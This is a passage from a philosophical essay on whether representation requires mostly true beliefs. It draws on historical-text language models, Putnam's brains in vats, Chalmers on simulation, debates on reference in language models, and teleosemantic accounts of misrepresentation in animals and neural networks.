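Levine and colleagues separated some of what Talkie couldn't have learned from what it got wrong. They trained a second model on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computation, and it did better than Talkie on tests of knowledge. When they removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930, the gap shrank by about half. They suspect the rest comes partly from the subjects that old books cover and partly from badly scanned pages. In one sample, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* was so garbled that whole phrases were unreadable. Many of Talkie's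 mistakes look unreasonable if its evidence is the text that publishers printed, but they are easier to excuse if its evidence is the text it received.

We also can't tell from the cutoff date what evidence a model had. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM gave correct information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced these answers to later volumes of long-running publications, which their filter had let through because the library recorded only the year each series began.

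*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that comes close to the principle of humanity. Each of its 866 questions specifies a context between 1831 and 1930. For the factual questions, a correct answer is what a source from that context would have given, whether or not it is true by modern standards. One question asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the point of view of a 1924 radio handbook. The right response is that there isn't enough information, because nobody made such an antenna until the 1940s.

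Talkie still did badly when judged this way. Its chat version scored 22.6 percent on questions of knowledge and inference, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose modern model, scored 96.1 percent. Talkie may have scored low partly because it struggles to follow complicated instructions. When Underwood and colleagues instead measured which of several answers each model gave the highest probability, the version of Talkie without chat training scored 44 percent, the best of the seven models they compared this way. But it was still wrong more often than right, so its errors aren't just those of a well-informed person in 1930. Astra's high score doesn't suggest that it shares the beliefs of 1924, because the researchers had told it whose point of view to take, and it could do that without sharing those beliefs.

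A model trained on false theories may also fail to adopt them. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, trained a small model on general English, with passages about modern astronomy filtered out, and then on works written before Copernicus. After the second stage, the share of its outputs that clearly favored an Earth-centered view had fallen from 3.3 to 1.9 percent, and the share with no stable position had risen from 41 to 54 percent. This is weak evidence about larger models, because most outputs were only partly coherent and some of the general text was recent. Still, it is a reason not to assume a model believes the claims in its training text. If this model has no beliefs about the Earth's motion, it isn't an example of a system with reasonable but false beliefs on the subject.

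Truth and knowledge also give different results for these models. If TypewriterLM guessed that a European war would begin in 1914, the guess would be true, but it wouldn't be knowledge unless the model had good grounds for it. If the answer came from a stray book printed in 1920, it might count as knowledge, if a model can gain knowledge from text.

### Which versions answer the skeptic

If a mind can have content as long as its errors are reasonable, then most of its beliefs could be false. The man in the sealed town could read forged newspapers for the rest of his life, and each new false belief would be as intelligible as the last. Grandy's principle compares the speaker with us, so it would guarantee that the speaker is mostly right only if we are mostly right, and the skeptic doubts that we are.

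A defender of the principle of humanity could respond that evidence consists of facts, so if the man's evidence is that there is bread on the table, at least that belief is true. But a skeptic will say his evidence is only that there seems to him to be bread, and nothing in the principle rules that out. The principle is more useful against skepticism about justification, where it gives an assurance that Davidson's own argument did not. If we can attribute beliefs to people only by finding them mostly reasonable, then nobody could have mostly unreasonable beliefs, at least by the interpreter's standards.

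Whatever a person knows is true, but choosing the interpretation that maximizes his knowledge doesn't ensure that he knows much. If the conspirators are thorough enough, the best interpretation of the man in the sealed town may credit him with very little knowledge of the world outside.

The same is true of maximizing truth, so an answer to the skeptic also needs a minimum. Davidson supplies one when he writes, in a passage that Jackman quotes, that if we can't interpret a creature as having beliefs that are "largely consistent and true by our own standards", we have no reason to think it has any beliefs. "Largely" brings back the problem of counting, and "by our own standards" brings back the problem of shared error. Davidson's causal argument avoids both problems if we apply it only to what people regularly see and touch. It would then imply that the man in the sealed town is usually right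 about his bread, his stove and his neighbors' faces, while leaving open whether he is right about anything beyond the walls.

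## Brains in vats, and systems that learn only from text or simulation

Unlike the man in the sealed town, who eats real bread, the beings in Putnam's (1981) *Brains in a vat* have never touched bread or anything else. In his story, every sentient creature is, and always has been, a brain in a vat of nutrients, so nobody is watching from outside. Machinery that came into existence by chance sends the brains the signals that eyes and ears would have sent, and they share a hallucination of streets, loaves and each other. These brains seem to be wrong about nearly everything. Putnam argues that they couldn't think that they were in a vat, and he concludes that we are not brains of this kind.

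### Why "vat" would not refer to vats

Putnam first asks what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. On a planet without trees, a passing spaceship drops a sheet of paper on which spilled paint happens to look exactly like a picture of a tree. Someone who finds it forms the same mental image that we have when we imagine a tree, but Putnam denies that this image represents a tree. Words and feelings don't help either. A man under hypnosis might silently recite Japanese sentences about trees, and feel that he understood them, without thinking about trees at all. Putnam concludes that what these people lack is causal contact with trees. The argument then runs as follows:

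1. A person's word can refer to a kind of thing only if she has had causal contact with things of that kind, or with things in terms of which she can describe them.
2. A brain that has always been in a vat has had no such contact with vats.
3. So its word "vat" does not refer to vats. If the word refers to anything, it refers to something that regularly prompts it, such as the vats that appear in the hallucination.
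4. So its sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is true only if, in the hallucination, it is a brain in a vat.
5. In the hallucination it has a body and walks around. So when it says "I am a brain in a vat", it says something false, if it says anything.

Under the second half of the first premise, a woman who has seen whales and tusks can refer to narwhals before she meets one. Putnam defends the second premise against the objection that the brain could not survive without its vat. He replies that the vat sustains the brain's use of every word, "tree" as much as "vat", so it has no special connection with the word "vat". People with ordinary bodies also say something false if they say "I am a brain in a vat", so the sentence is false whoever says it.

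We can infer from the causal premise only what the brain's words do not refer to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* notes that the premise states a necessary condition for reference, which even some opponents of externalism appear to accept. Putnam mentions theories on which "tree" would refer to trees in the hallucination, or to the electrical impulses behind them. On those theories, he writes, a brain that thinks there is a tree in front of it is "right, not wrong". If all such theories are false, its thought may have no content. In either case, the brain would not be mostly wrong about trees.

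### A world made of computation

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) argues directly that a brain in a vat would be mostly right. He doesn't rely on the causal theory of reference, because causal contact with things is not always enough for a word to refer. Chemists who spoke of phlogiston had often observed burning things, but their word referred to nothing.

Chalmers asks us to consider three hypotheses about our own world. Perhaps physical particles consist of computations, as molecules consist of atoms. Perhaps beings outside our space and time created the universe. Perhaps our minds are also outside physical space and exchange signals with our bodies, roughly as Descartes believed. Accepting all three would give us no reason to doubt that we have hands. He then argues that, if the creators designed the computations as a simulation, these hypotheses describe the situation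 of a mind that has always been connected to a computer simulation of a whole world. So if we were in such a simulation, we would still have hands, and they would be made of bits.

From outside, we would describe such a mind's words as referring to virtual things. In the film *The Matrix*, Neo believes he has hair while his real body lies bald in a pod. Chalmers thinks this belief is true because Neo's word "hair" refers to virtual hair, which he has.

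The argument depends on the claim that computations of the right structure, connected to our experience, could be what tables and hands are made of. *The Simulation Hypothesis* discusses an objection from the philosopher Terence Horgan, who thinks our word "space" can refer only to something that meets further conditions, which a simulation does not meet. Chalmers's argument gives a reason to doubt this. If physicists discovered that ordinary space consisted of computations, most of us would say they had found out what space is, rather than that nothing is next to anything else.

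Even so, Chalmers's view does not support the claim that a mind must be mostly right in order to represent anything. He imagines someone whose experiences have no cause and resemble ours by an enormous coincidence, and he accepts that this person's beliefs about an external world would be false. He also accepts that if a simulation covered only one neighborhood, its inhabitants would be wrong about places farther away. He compares them with the hero of *The Truman Show*, who lives on a television set among actors without knowing it. Truman is right about his table but wrong about much else.

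### Truth at the price of a different subject

Someone outside the vat can describe the brain's belief that there is bread on the table as a false belief about bread or as a true belief about something in the program. Either way, the brain has no true belief about bread. Putnam and Chalmers each avoid the conclusion that the brain is massively mistaken by reinterpreting what its thoughts are about.

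Chalmers can fairly reply that the brain has not lost anything it ever had. If we are in a simulation ourselves, then bread has always been made of bits, and we are right about it. The drawback appears only when someone outside the simulation compares what the brain calls bread with their own bread, and we are always in that outside position with machines.

This protection from error also does not cover every belief. Chalmers thinks "hair" and "Tucson" would refer to different things in a simulation than they do outside one, but "friend" would not. Suppose a woman in a simulation has spent forty years with a husband who is only a pattern in the program and has no mind. She is right that he has hair, but wrong that he loves her, since love requires a mind.

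Thomas Nagel thinks a skeptic can restate the doubt. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* quotes, he grants that a brain in a vat can't think that it is one, and suggests that we may likewise lack the concepts to think the truth about ourselves. Gary Ebbs replies that an externalist can't make sense of truths so alien to us. The new concepts we acquire when we learn Danish or Chinese still concern the same world of things in space and time. Ebbs's reply seems too strict. Chalmers defines "envatted" as having a mind that exchanges signals with a computer simulation, and these terms are general enough for a brain in a vat to use. So even a brain that could not truly think "I am a brain in a vat" could truly think "I am envatted".

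### The recently envatted brain

Putnam's argument applies only to brains that have always been in a vat. If somebody removed a woman's brain last night and connected it to a simulation of Las Vegas, she would be in the position of Sosa's sleeping victim. Her words would keep their old meanings, so Chalmers and Putnam would both have to say she was wrong to think she was in a casino.

Chalmers points out that most of the captive's beliefs would still be true, including where she was born and that there is water in the oceans. So the case shows only that a person can be wrong about almost everything around her, not that she can be wrong about almost everything. But she will keep acquiring false beliefs as long as her words keep their old meanings. If the meanings eventually shift to fit the simulation, as some externalists would expect, she will become right again just by staying captive long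 enough.

Some philosophers, including Putnam, answer the skeptic here by pointing out that no surgeon can yet keep a brain alive in a vat. Thorpe, in *Closure Scepticism and The Vat Argument*, argues that the possibility of having been envatted only recently doesn't give the skeptic what she needs. Whether or not this argument succeeds, a theory that ties content to a person's history allows her beliefs about her present surroundings to be false.

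### Knowing what one's own words mean

Another objection is that a person may not be able to use Putnam's argument to learn that she isn't in a vat. The argument shows that her sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true, but to conclude that she isn't a brain in a vat, she also has to know what the sentence means. Suppose a visitor learns that a note on a kitchen door, "Burro: no", is true. She can't tell what the kitchen lacks unless she knows whether the note is in Italian, in which *burro* means butter, or Spanish, in which it means donkey. Anthony Brueckner argued that a person who doesn't know whether she is in a vat is in a similar position, because she doesn't know whether she is speaking English or the language of the vat.

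David Christensen replied that she doesn't need to know which of these languages she speaks. Whichever it is, she can use her own word "brain" to say that "brain" refers to brains. This gives a shorter argument. If she were a brain in a vat, her word "brain" would not refer to brains. It does refer to brains, so she isn't a brain in a vat. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reply may contradict the argument's first premise. If she is entitled to say that "brain" refers to brains whatever her situation, then she should say that it would do so even if she were in a vat. Ebbs therefore reads Putnam as starting from what we already believe about brains, vats and language. On that reading, the argument may show that our beliefs give us no reason to take the possibility of being in a vat seriously, but it can't help someone who has suspended those beliefs.

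In *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Ludwig (1992) thinks the causal theory is compatible with our knowing what we mean, but that Putnam's defense of it is not. Putnam's stories about spilled paint and hypnosis assume that everything in a person's awareness could stay the same while her thoughts were about something else, or about nothing. Ludwig argues that the person would then have no basis for knowing what she is thinking about. If we reject the assumption, Putnam's argument for the theory fails.

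These problems are serious for someone trying to prove from the inside that she is not in a vat, but much less so for an engineer, who can look up how a machine's states came about.

### A robot that learned about doors in a simulator

Suppose engineers train an agent to move through simulated buildings, and find an internal state that is usually active when a simulated door is ahead. They test this state in 10,000 simulated rooms, half of which have a door. The state is active in 4,900 of the rooms with a door and inactive in 4,900 of the rooms without one, so it tracks simulated doors with 98 percent accuracy.

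If the state is about simulated doors, it is right in 9,800 rooms and wrong in 200, so the agent is very well informed about them. But if the state is about real doors, it is false all 5,000 times it is active, because there are no real doors in the simulator. On this reading, the state is right only in the half of the rooms where it is inactive, while a broken detector that never became active would be right in all of them.

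So the 98 percent figure measures the state's accuracy only if the state is about simulated doors. If it is about real doors, the figure measures how closely the state follows something other than what it represents. The figure is the same either way, so the engineers can't use it to decide which doors the state is about.

The choice becomes awkward when the agent is put in a robot and sent into a hospital, where it gets through 90 of the first 100 doorways. Chalmers says that a recently envatted person's thoughts remain anchored to the world she grew up in. The robot has moved in the other direction, from a simulation to the real world. If its state is still about simulated doors, the state is false every time it guides the robot through a real one, which is strange given how well the robot is doing. We could avoid this by taking the state to be about openings that the agent can pass through,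 whatever they are made of. "Door" would then be more like "friend" than like "Tucson", and the state could be true in both the simulation and the hospital.

Even on that reading, the test covered only the simulator's doors. If none of them was made of glass, the hospital can infer very little from the 98 percent result about how the robot will handle glass doors. No theory of content can supply that information, because the hospital needs to know what the robot will do in conditions nobody has tested.

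### Words with a history

Putnam also discussed a machine that receives and produces only text. It can talk eloquently about the scenery of New England, but it has no senses and couldn't recognize an apple. Two such machines could keep talking to each other even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam concluded that their words refer to nothing. The programmers had seen apples, but he thought this connection too weak, because the machines would talk the same way whether or not apples still existed.

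That reason would rule out too many cases of reference. A prisoner in a windowless cell would go on using the word "apple" for years after a blight had killed every apple tree, and he would still be referring to apples. Putnam could answer that the prisoner can do this because he once ate them, but most of us can refer to people and places that we know only from what others have written.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about Peano is the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel proved this, so when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano. His word "Peano" therefore still refers to Peano, because it reached him through a chain of speakers that goes back to Peano himself. The text used to train a language model has the same kind of history. Mandelkern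 and Linzen suggest that this may be enough for the model's words to refer too, even though the model has no access to that history.

In another thought experiment, Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to send messages about Peano, most people would accept that the messages were about Peano. The case is persuasive, but Izzy has a human brain, and some people will think that is why his messages can be about Peano.

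If this account is right, it counts against inferring accuracy from reference. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is false, but the chain still connects his word to Peano. On Davidson's causal account, by contrast, a plain belief is about whatever usually causes it, so it is usually true. If a language model's words refer as Luke's do, the sentences it produces could be about Peano even if nearly all of them were false.

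In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply in *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag denies that history alone determines reference. "Water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen, but every sample of water people have talked about contained oxygen, so the word's history goes back to both. Ordinary speakers' deference to chemists doesn't settle the matter, because chemists themselves use "water" more or less strictly depending on the experiment. Kripke's causal chains inspired the view that history is enough, but Ostertag, like Hattangadi and Schoubye, notes that Kripke also requires anyone who borrows a name to intend to use it as others do. Ostertag sees no barrier in principle to language models' words referring if the models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to others, but he doubts that either condition holds.

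The point about oxygen is correct, but it is as much a problem for people as for machines. A child's word "water" has the same history, so something else must explain why it doesn't refer to oxygen. The point therefore shows that the theory is incomplete, not that models' words fail to refer. The point about intentions is more damaging to the case for language models. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to our speech community, saying they have no decisive argument that it does.

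Other writers look for a different source of reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that training connects a model to Kripke's chains, and compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. On this view, a model's outputs can be true or false because its designers meant it to produce true answers, just as a thermostat's display can be true even though the thermostat intends nothing. Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that outputs can be meaningful because they depend on a language that already exists, even if nothing inside the model is about anything. Neither proposal would show that the model itself represents Peano.

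### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask about the internal states. Their title adapts Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, which asked how a computer's symbols could have meaning of their own instead of borrowing it from the people who read them. Language models work with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the same question arises for these. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state hooks onto something in the world if it meets two conditions:

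- It carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of other people's words.
- Evolution, learning or training selected it because carrying that information helped the system to succeed.

The second condition resembles the function-based theories of content that philosophers developed for animals. It also explains why a camera or a robot body is not enough, because a model that receives images may have learned only patterns among pixels. A model that receives only text may meet both conditions.

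Their main example is fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to make chatbots more helpful and accurate. They argue that if this training preserves an internal state because it helps the model give true answers, the state is about the world. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text can be enough in restricted domains such as board games, where a record of the position helps predict the next move.

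*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. One answer is that grounding would allow the model's own states, not just its outputs, to be false.

One weakness of the argument from fine-tuning is that training on people's ratings of a chatbot's answers rewards the answers they approve of, which may be false. Suppose most raters believe Napoleon was unusually short, although he was about average height for his time. Training will favor states that lead the model to say he was short. If a state's content depends on what training selected for, those states might be about what raters accept, which would make them accurate, or about Napoleon's height, which would make them false. Developers can reduce the problem by checking answers against reliable records, but only for questions that such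 records settle.

### Right about text, right about the world

Before any fine-tuning, training rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90 percent to "short" after the words "Napoleon was unusually", and writers do continue the sentence that way nine times out of ten. The state behind this prediction is exactly right if it is about what people write, but wrong if it is about Napoleon, who was not unusually short. A low rate of prediction errors therefore shows that a model's states are mostly right if they are about text, but not that they would be mostly right if they were about the world.

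Different states in one model could also be about different things. One might track what people usually say about Napoleon's height, and another his actual height. A model with both could predict the myth in a pub conversation and its correction in an encyclopedia. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that some contents may not match any human concept. If so, researchers who test a state against "short" or "door" might be scoring it on something it isn't about.

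A model can be right about both text and the world when the two are closely connected. In a board game such as Othello, anyone who knows the rules can work out the position from a record of the moves. The taxi network learned from directions for routes through real streets, and it ended up with a good map of those streets. If the city closes a street tomorrow, the network will still predict the old routes as well as it did before. If its states are about those routes, they will be as accurate as ever, but if they are about Manhattan, they will be wrong about one street, even though nothing inside the network has changed.

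## Theories on which a state can represent and usually be wrong

Philosophers' theories of how animals represent things are the source of the suggestion that a state is about whatever training selected it to carry information about. These theories are the strongest case against the claim that a mind must be mostly right to represent anything. On some of them, an animal's signal can be false nine times out of ten and still have a definite content.

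Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Jerry Fodor all defend tracking theories, which identify representing with a causal or correlational relation between a state and the world under specified conditions. The conditions matter because a state stands in such relations to many things. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, describes migratory birds that navigate by sensing magnetic fields, so that one state may track both Florida and geomagnetic south. A state also tracks the things that trigger it by mistake. If it represented everything it tracks, it could never be wrong. A brain region that responds to both faces and face-like electrical outlets, for example, would represent "face or face-like outlet", and its response would be correct either way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

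### How to tell mistakes from correct uses

On Dretske's original theory, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), a state represents what it carries information about at the end of the period in which its owner learns to use it. A boy who has finished learning "kangaroo" has the thought only when a kangaroo is there, so if a wallaby triggers it years later, he makes a mistake. But perhaps a wallaby would also have triggered the thought while he was learning, had one appeared. In that case, it seems arbitrary to say that his thought was ever about kangaroos alone. Dretske later gave rewards a larger role. When some feature of the surroundings causes a state, and the state leads to behavior that brings a reward, the link between state and behavior grows stronger and the state acquires the function of indicating that feature.

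Fodor identified what a thought is about by asking which of its causes depend on which others. A fat horse in the distance can make a farmhand think "cow", but only because cows make him think "cow". Cows would do so even if horses never did, so Fodor concludes that the thought is about cows. It would still be about cows if the farmhand's eyesight were so poor that he mistook a hundred horses for cows each time he recognized a real one. In 1990 Fodor added that what a thought is about must actually have caused some instances of it.

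Millikan's theory is a form of teleosemantics, which explains content by function. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but they pass from one generation to the next because they pump blood, so pumping is their function. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, describes one of Millikan's examples. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and the beavers that hear the splash take cover. Taking cover helped their ancestors survive only when there was danger at the time and place of the splash, so according to Millikan, the splash represents danger at that time and place.

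### An alarm that is false nine times in ten

Suppose the beavers in a colony hear 1,000 splashes, and there is danger on only 100 of those occasions. Diving for cover uses 1 unit of energy. Staying put when there is danger does as much harm, on average, as losing 50 units, because some of the beavers die.

| Occasions | Splashes | Cost of always diving | Cost of never diving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 100 | 100 | 5,000 |
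| No danger | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Beavers that always dive gain 4,900 units from the true alarms and lose 900 on the false ones, so they are better off by 4,000. Always diving would still benefit them if only three splashes in a hundred were true. So the true splashes, though a small minority, explain why beavers go on splashing and diving. By Millikan's reasoning, every splash therefore means that there is danger, even though nine out of ten are false.

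We could instead take a splash to mean that there may be danger, which would make almost every splash true. Millikan's test counts against this, because the risk was the same on all 1,000 occasions and diving helped on only 100. That isn't conclusive, since the benefit over many generations comes from the policy of diving at that level of risk. But if we read every false alarm as a true report of risk, it is hard to say what a false alarm is.

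Some real animals may be in the same position. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, Artiga (2013) argues that theories like Millikan's can accommodate most cases in which an animal keeps getting something wrong. One example is the cockroach, whose rear appendages sense moving air. A strong enough puff activates a set of neurons, and the cockroach runs. The neurons' activity means something like "there is a predator around", but it is probably false most of the time, because most puffs of air don't come from predators. Evolution tends to produce many false alarms when failing to detect a single predator can be fatal.

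These examples show that one kind of signal can be mostly false, while the mostly-correct claim covers everything a system endorses. A beaver might be wrong about danger and right about its lodge, dam and food. If every quiet minute also counted as a signal that all was well, the alarm system would be right nearly all the time. But Millikan's theory doesn't require true signals to outnumber false ones, either within one kind or across all of them. If all of an animal's signals worked like the splash, most would be false and each would still have its content. Such an animal is unlikely, because finding food usually takes more accuracy than fleeing, but the theory contradicts the mostly-correct claim just by allowing that such an animal is possible. Those who explain content by judgment will reply that a splash doesn't have content in the way a belief does, but that is an objection to the whole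 approach rather than to how much error it allows.

### Where these theories still require truth

These theories do give truth a role, mainly in a state's history. In Millikan's theory, signals must have been true often enough, and useful enough when true, to explain why the animals that used them survived. In Dretske's, the state must have carried the right information while its owner was learning. The first version of Fodor's theory required no true instances, but his later version requires some.

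An individual may therefore be wrong all its life. Toads snap at small dark things that move like prey. Artiga considers a toad that grows up in a laboratory, where all the moving black things it sees are food pellets. If its visual state means "fly" because catching flies kept its ancestors alive, the toad is wrong every time. If flies died out, every toad would always be wrong. The girl who has seen only garden hoses would also be wrong every time if her readiness to think "snake" evolved because it saved her ancestors from snakes.

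This result depends on the details of the theory. The philosopher Karen Neander held that the toad's state represents small, dark, moving objects, because such objects reliably produce it and toads that responded to them caught more flies. On her view, the laboratory toad is right every time. On Millikan's view it is wrong every time, because she looks at what made the response useful rather than at what triggers it.

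A state can have a content that has never been true, provided it belongs to a system in which other contents sometimes have been. A bee's dance shows other bees the direction of nectar, and each direction has its own dance. Mendelovici (2016) imagines that by chance there has never been nectar in one direction from any hive. A dance for that direction would still mean that there is nectar there, because other dances that were sometimes true established the rule connecting dances with directions. On this theory, the network imagined at the start could also represent streets despite its mostly false map of Manhattan. If training had selected a general rule connecting its states with places, and the rule had worked for some streets, the network could represent all the others falsely.

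So these theories accept the possible-error claim and reject the mostly-correct claim. Most accept a historical version of the some-correct claim, on which some signals must have been true at some time, perhaps long before the individual was born. That gives a person very little reason to think her present beliefs are true.

### Mendelovici's objection

Mendelovici argues that these theories still rule out too much error. She compares minds with exams. An exam can give the same students the same scores year after year and yet measure how long they prepared instead of how able they are. Similarly, a mind might respond to the world very consistently and be wrong every time. She calls this reliable misrepresentation, and in her 2016 paper she defines it by three conditions. A representation *R* reliably misrepresents a property *P* for an organism if and only if:

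- *R* represents *P*;
- whenever the organism uses *R* to attribute *P* to something, the attribution is false;
- these attributions reliably occur in the presence of some type of state of affairs.

Her main example is color. If nothing were really colored, and surfaces only reflected some wavelengths of light more than others, a ripe tomato would still look red every time, and that experience would always be false. It would also be useful, because a woman who always saw her car as red could find it in a parking lot even though it wasn't red.

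Tracking theories have trouble allowing that an experience could represent redness if nothing were ever red, because the experience works so well. If seeing ripe fruit as red helped our ancestors find it, then on this supposition it helped because the experience was connected with a certain kind of surface. Millikan's theory therefore implies that the experience represents that kind of surface, which makes it true. Dretske's theory gives the same result, because redness never caused a rewarded response. On Fodor's theory, the experience represents redness only if the surfaces' effect on us depends on redness's effect on us, but the surfaces affect us even though redness causes nothing.

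Mendelovici wants a theory to allow what she calls clean cases, in which a false representation is useful, stable across generations and firmly connected to its causes. Tracking theories exclude these because the conditions that fix a state's content are also conditions in which the state works well. On these theories, a state can be false only if something else has also gone wrong, such as poor light or a change of environment. A tracking theorist could suppose that our ancestors lived in a colored world that later lost its colors, so that our experiences still represent colors and are all false. Mendelovici points out that this would not last, because selection would come to favor the experiences for their connection with surfaces, and our descendants' experiences would then represent surfaces instead.

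Artiga first replied that false alarms fit Mendelovici's original definition, which required only that most or all of the attributions be false. She accepted the point and changed "most or all" to "all". Artiga then conceded that Millikan's theory excludes the clean cases, but he thought this harmless because he saw it as another way of stating the theory. If a state represents whatever explains its selection, then nothing it fails to represent can explain that selection.

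Mendelovici answers that an obvious consequence of a theory can still be false, and she offers two reasons to reject this one. The first is that reliable misrepresentation might explain some of our behavior. People can find a dictionary in a dark room by its weight, yet they may expect it to be hard to lift on the moon. Perhaps they experience heaviness as a property the book has by itself, when they are responding to a relation between the book and the Earth. That experience would be consistent enough to help them find the book in the dark, but because it is false, it would also lead them to the wrong expectation about the moon.

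A tracking theorist can explain the same facts by saying that the experience correctly presents the book as hard to lift here, but people wrongly infer it would be hard to lift anywhere. Mendelovici allows that other explanations are possible, but she objects to a theory of content that rules hers out before anyone has studied the case. Her objection is reasonable as long as we have some other way to find out what the experience represents.

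Her second reason is that tracking theories make it too easy to prove that things exist. A woman could notice that she has experiences of redness and that they are useful in the way they were for her ancestors, then conclude from the theory that some things are or were red, without examining any surfaces. Artiga accepts the inference. He says that if a property explains why a mechanism evolved, that property must have existed, and that scientists reason this way. For example, some scientists doubt that people evolved a fear of spiders, because only about 0.1 percent of the 35,000 species are poisonous.

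Mendelovici thinks those scientists are asking whether the fear would have been useful, not whether it would have been accurate. A false belief that every spider is deadly might have saved children by keeping them away from woodpiles full of snakes. Artiga could reply that the fear would then represent snakes, or whatever else made it useful. But people with the fear look for spiders, talk about spiders and calm down when the spider has gone. This sort of evidence about what the fear represents doesn't depend on a tracking theory, and it counts against his reply.

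Neither side has shown what experiences of color represent. Artiga denies that we can learn this by introspection, while Mendelovici thinks we can, with help from the inferences people draw. If Mendelovici is right, a whole family of experiences could always have been false, and even the historical requirement of truth is too strong. If Artiga is right, our experiences of color are true, but only because, like the beliefs of a brain in a vat, they are about something other than what they seem to be about. Neither view supports the claim that a mind must be mostly right to represent anything.

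### Testing for representation in a neural network

A neural network has no ancestors in the biological sense, but researchers can examine and alter its internal states far more freely than an animal's. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), drew on theories of content for animals to propose three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its inputs:

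- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property.

Harding imagines the language model BERT judging whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejecting "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some activation normally distinguishes nouns from verbs, later layers rely on it, and it had the wrong value this time. The first two conditions help explain why the model usually succeeds, and the third is meant to explain its failures. The researcher could test the explanation by changing the activation to its value for nouns and seeing whether BERT then accepted the sentence.

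These criteria set no minimum accuracy. If danger is present in one minute out of a thousand overall, but in one out of ten when a beaver splashes, the splash carries information about danger although it is usually false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets a stricter standard for belief. Its counterpart to Harding's information criterion is a requirement of accuracy, and it treats the misrepresentation criterion as redundant. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops the misrepresentation criterion, because representing and misrepresenting explain nothing by themselves. That is true, but a state that could never be wrong couldn't help explain BERT's mistake either. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

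### When an exact description leaves no mistakes

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply the three criteria to networks that carry out an algorithm. In one task, a network sees two pairs of pictures, perhaps of shapes and faces, and must say whether the pairs are alike in the following respect: either both pairs match, or neither does. A simple algorithm compares the first two pictures, then the second two, and then the results. To show that a network implements this algorithm, researchers look for a translation τ from the network's states to the steps of the algorithm. The translation must satisfy

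τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*ω(ᵢ)),

where *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is a change that someone makes to the network, and ω(*i*) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. In other words, altering the network and translating the outcome gives the same result as making the corresponding alteration to the algorithm.

Suppose there are ten facial expressions, giving 100 ordered pairs. One state in the network is active whenever the two expressions match, but also when a frown comes before a grimace. If the state means "these expressions match", it is right on 99 pairs and wrong on one. If it means "these expressions match, or a frown comes before a grimace", it is right on all 100. This is the disjunction problem again. Geiger and colleagues conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation here only if we may prefer a simpler, less exact algorithm to one that fits perfectly. They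 suggest that the simpler algorithm may better predict what the network will do in new cases, or that a larger system may tend to correct the odd response as an error.

This account can allow a state to be usually false, even though it seems to allow much less error than Millikan's theory does. The simpler algorithm has to fit nearly all possible inputs, but it need not fit the ones the network most often meets. If nine out of ten pairs in actual use were a frown followed by a grimace, the network would be wrong nine times out of ten without any change to its internal structure.

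But structure alone can't determine what a network represents. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under modest assumptions, every network implements every algorithm if researchers may use any translation between them, however contrived. Limiting researchers to simple translations helps. Geiger and colleagues also think researchers can't explain what a network will do in new situations without understanding how it learns.

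### Whether training can take the place of evolution

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. The models' states carry information about the world, affect what the models do, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share a structure with what they represent, and result from a selection process. As evidence that the states carry information, they cite the Othello probes, which had an error rate of 1.7 percent. As evidence of shared structure, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3, an early text-only model from OpenAI, was given examples that used only some compass directions and could then answer questions about the opposite ones.

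The evidence comes from several models and doesn't show that any single state meets all five conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention failures, such as models that learn that A is B but can't produce the statement that B is A. They accept that the conditions are a matter of degree and that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them. Still, each condition has some support, and the last matters most here because it determines whether a theory like Millikan's applies to machines.

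Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection, since both preserve what works. The one crucial difference they see is that mutations are random, while each step of training changes the network in a direction that reduces its errors, but they don't think this matters to function. They seem right. Dretske already allowed an animal's states to acquire functions through rewards during its own life, without random mutation or offspring. A state's function depends on the state being there because of what it did, and training can make that true.

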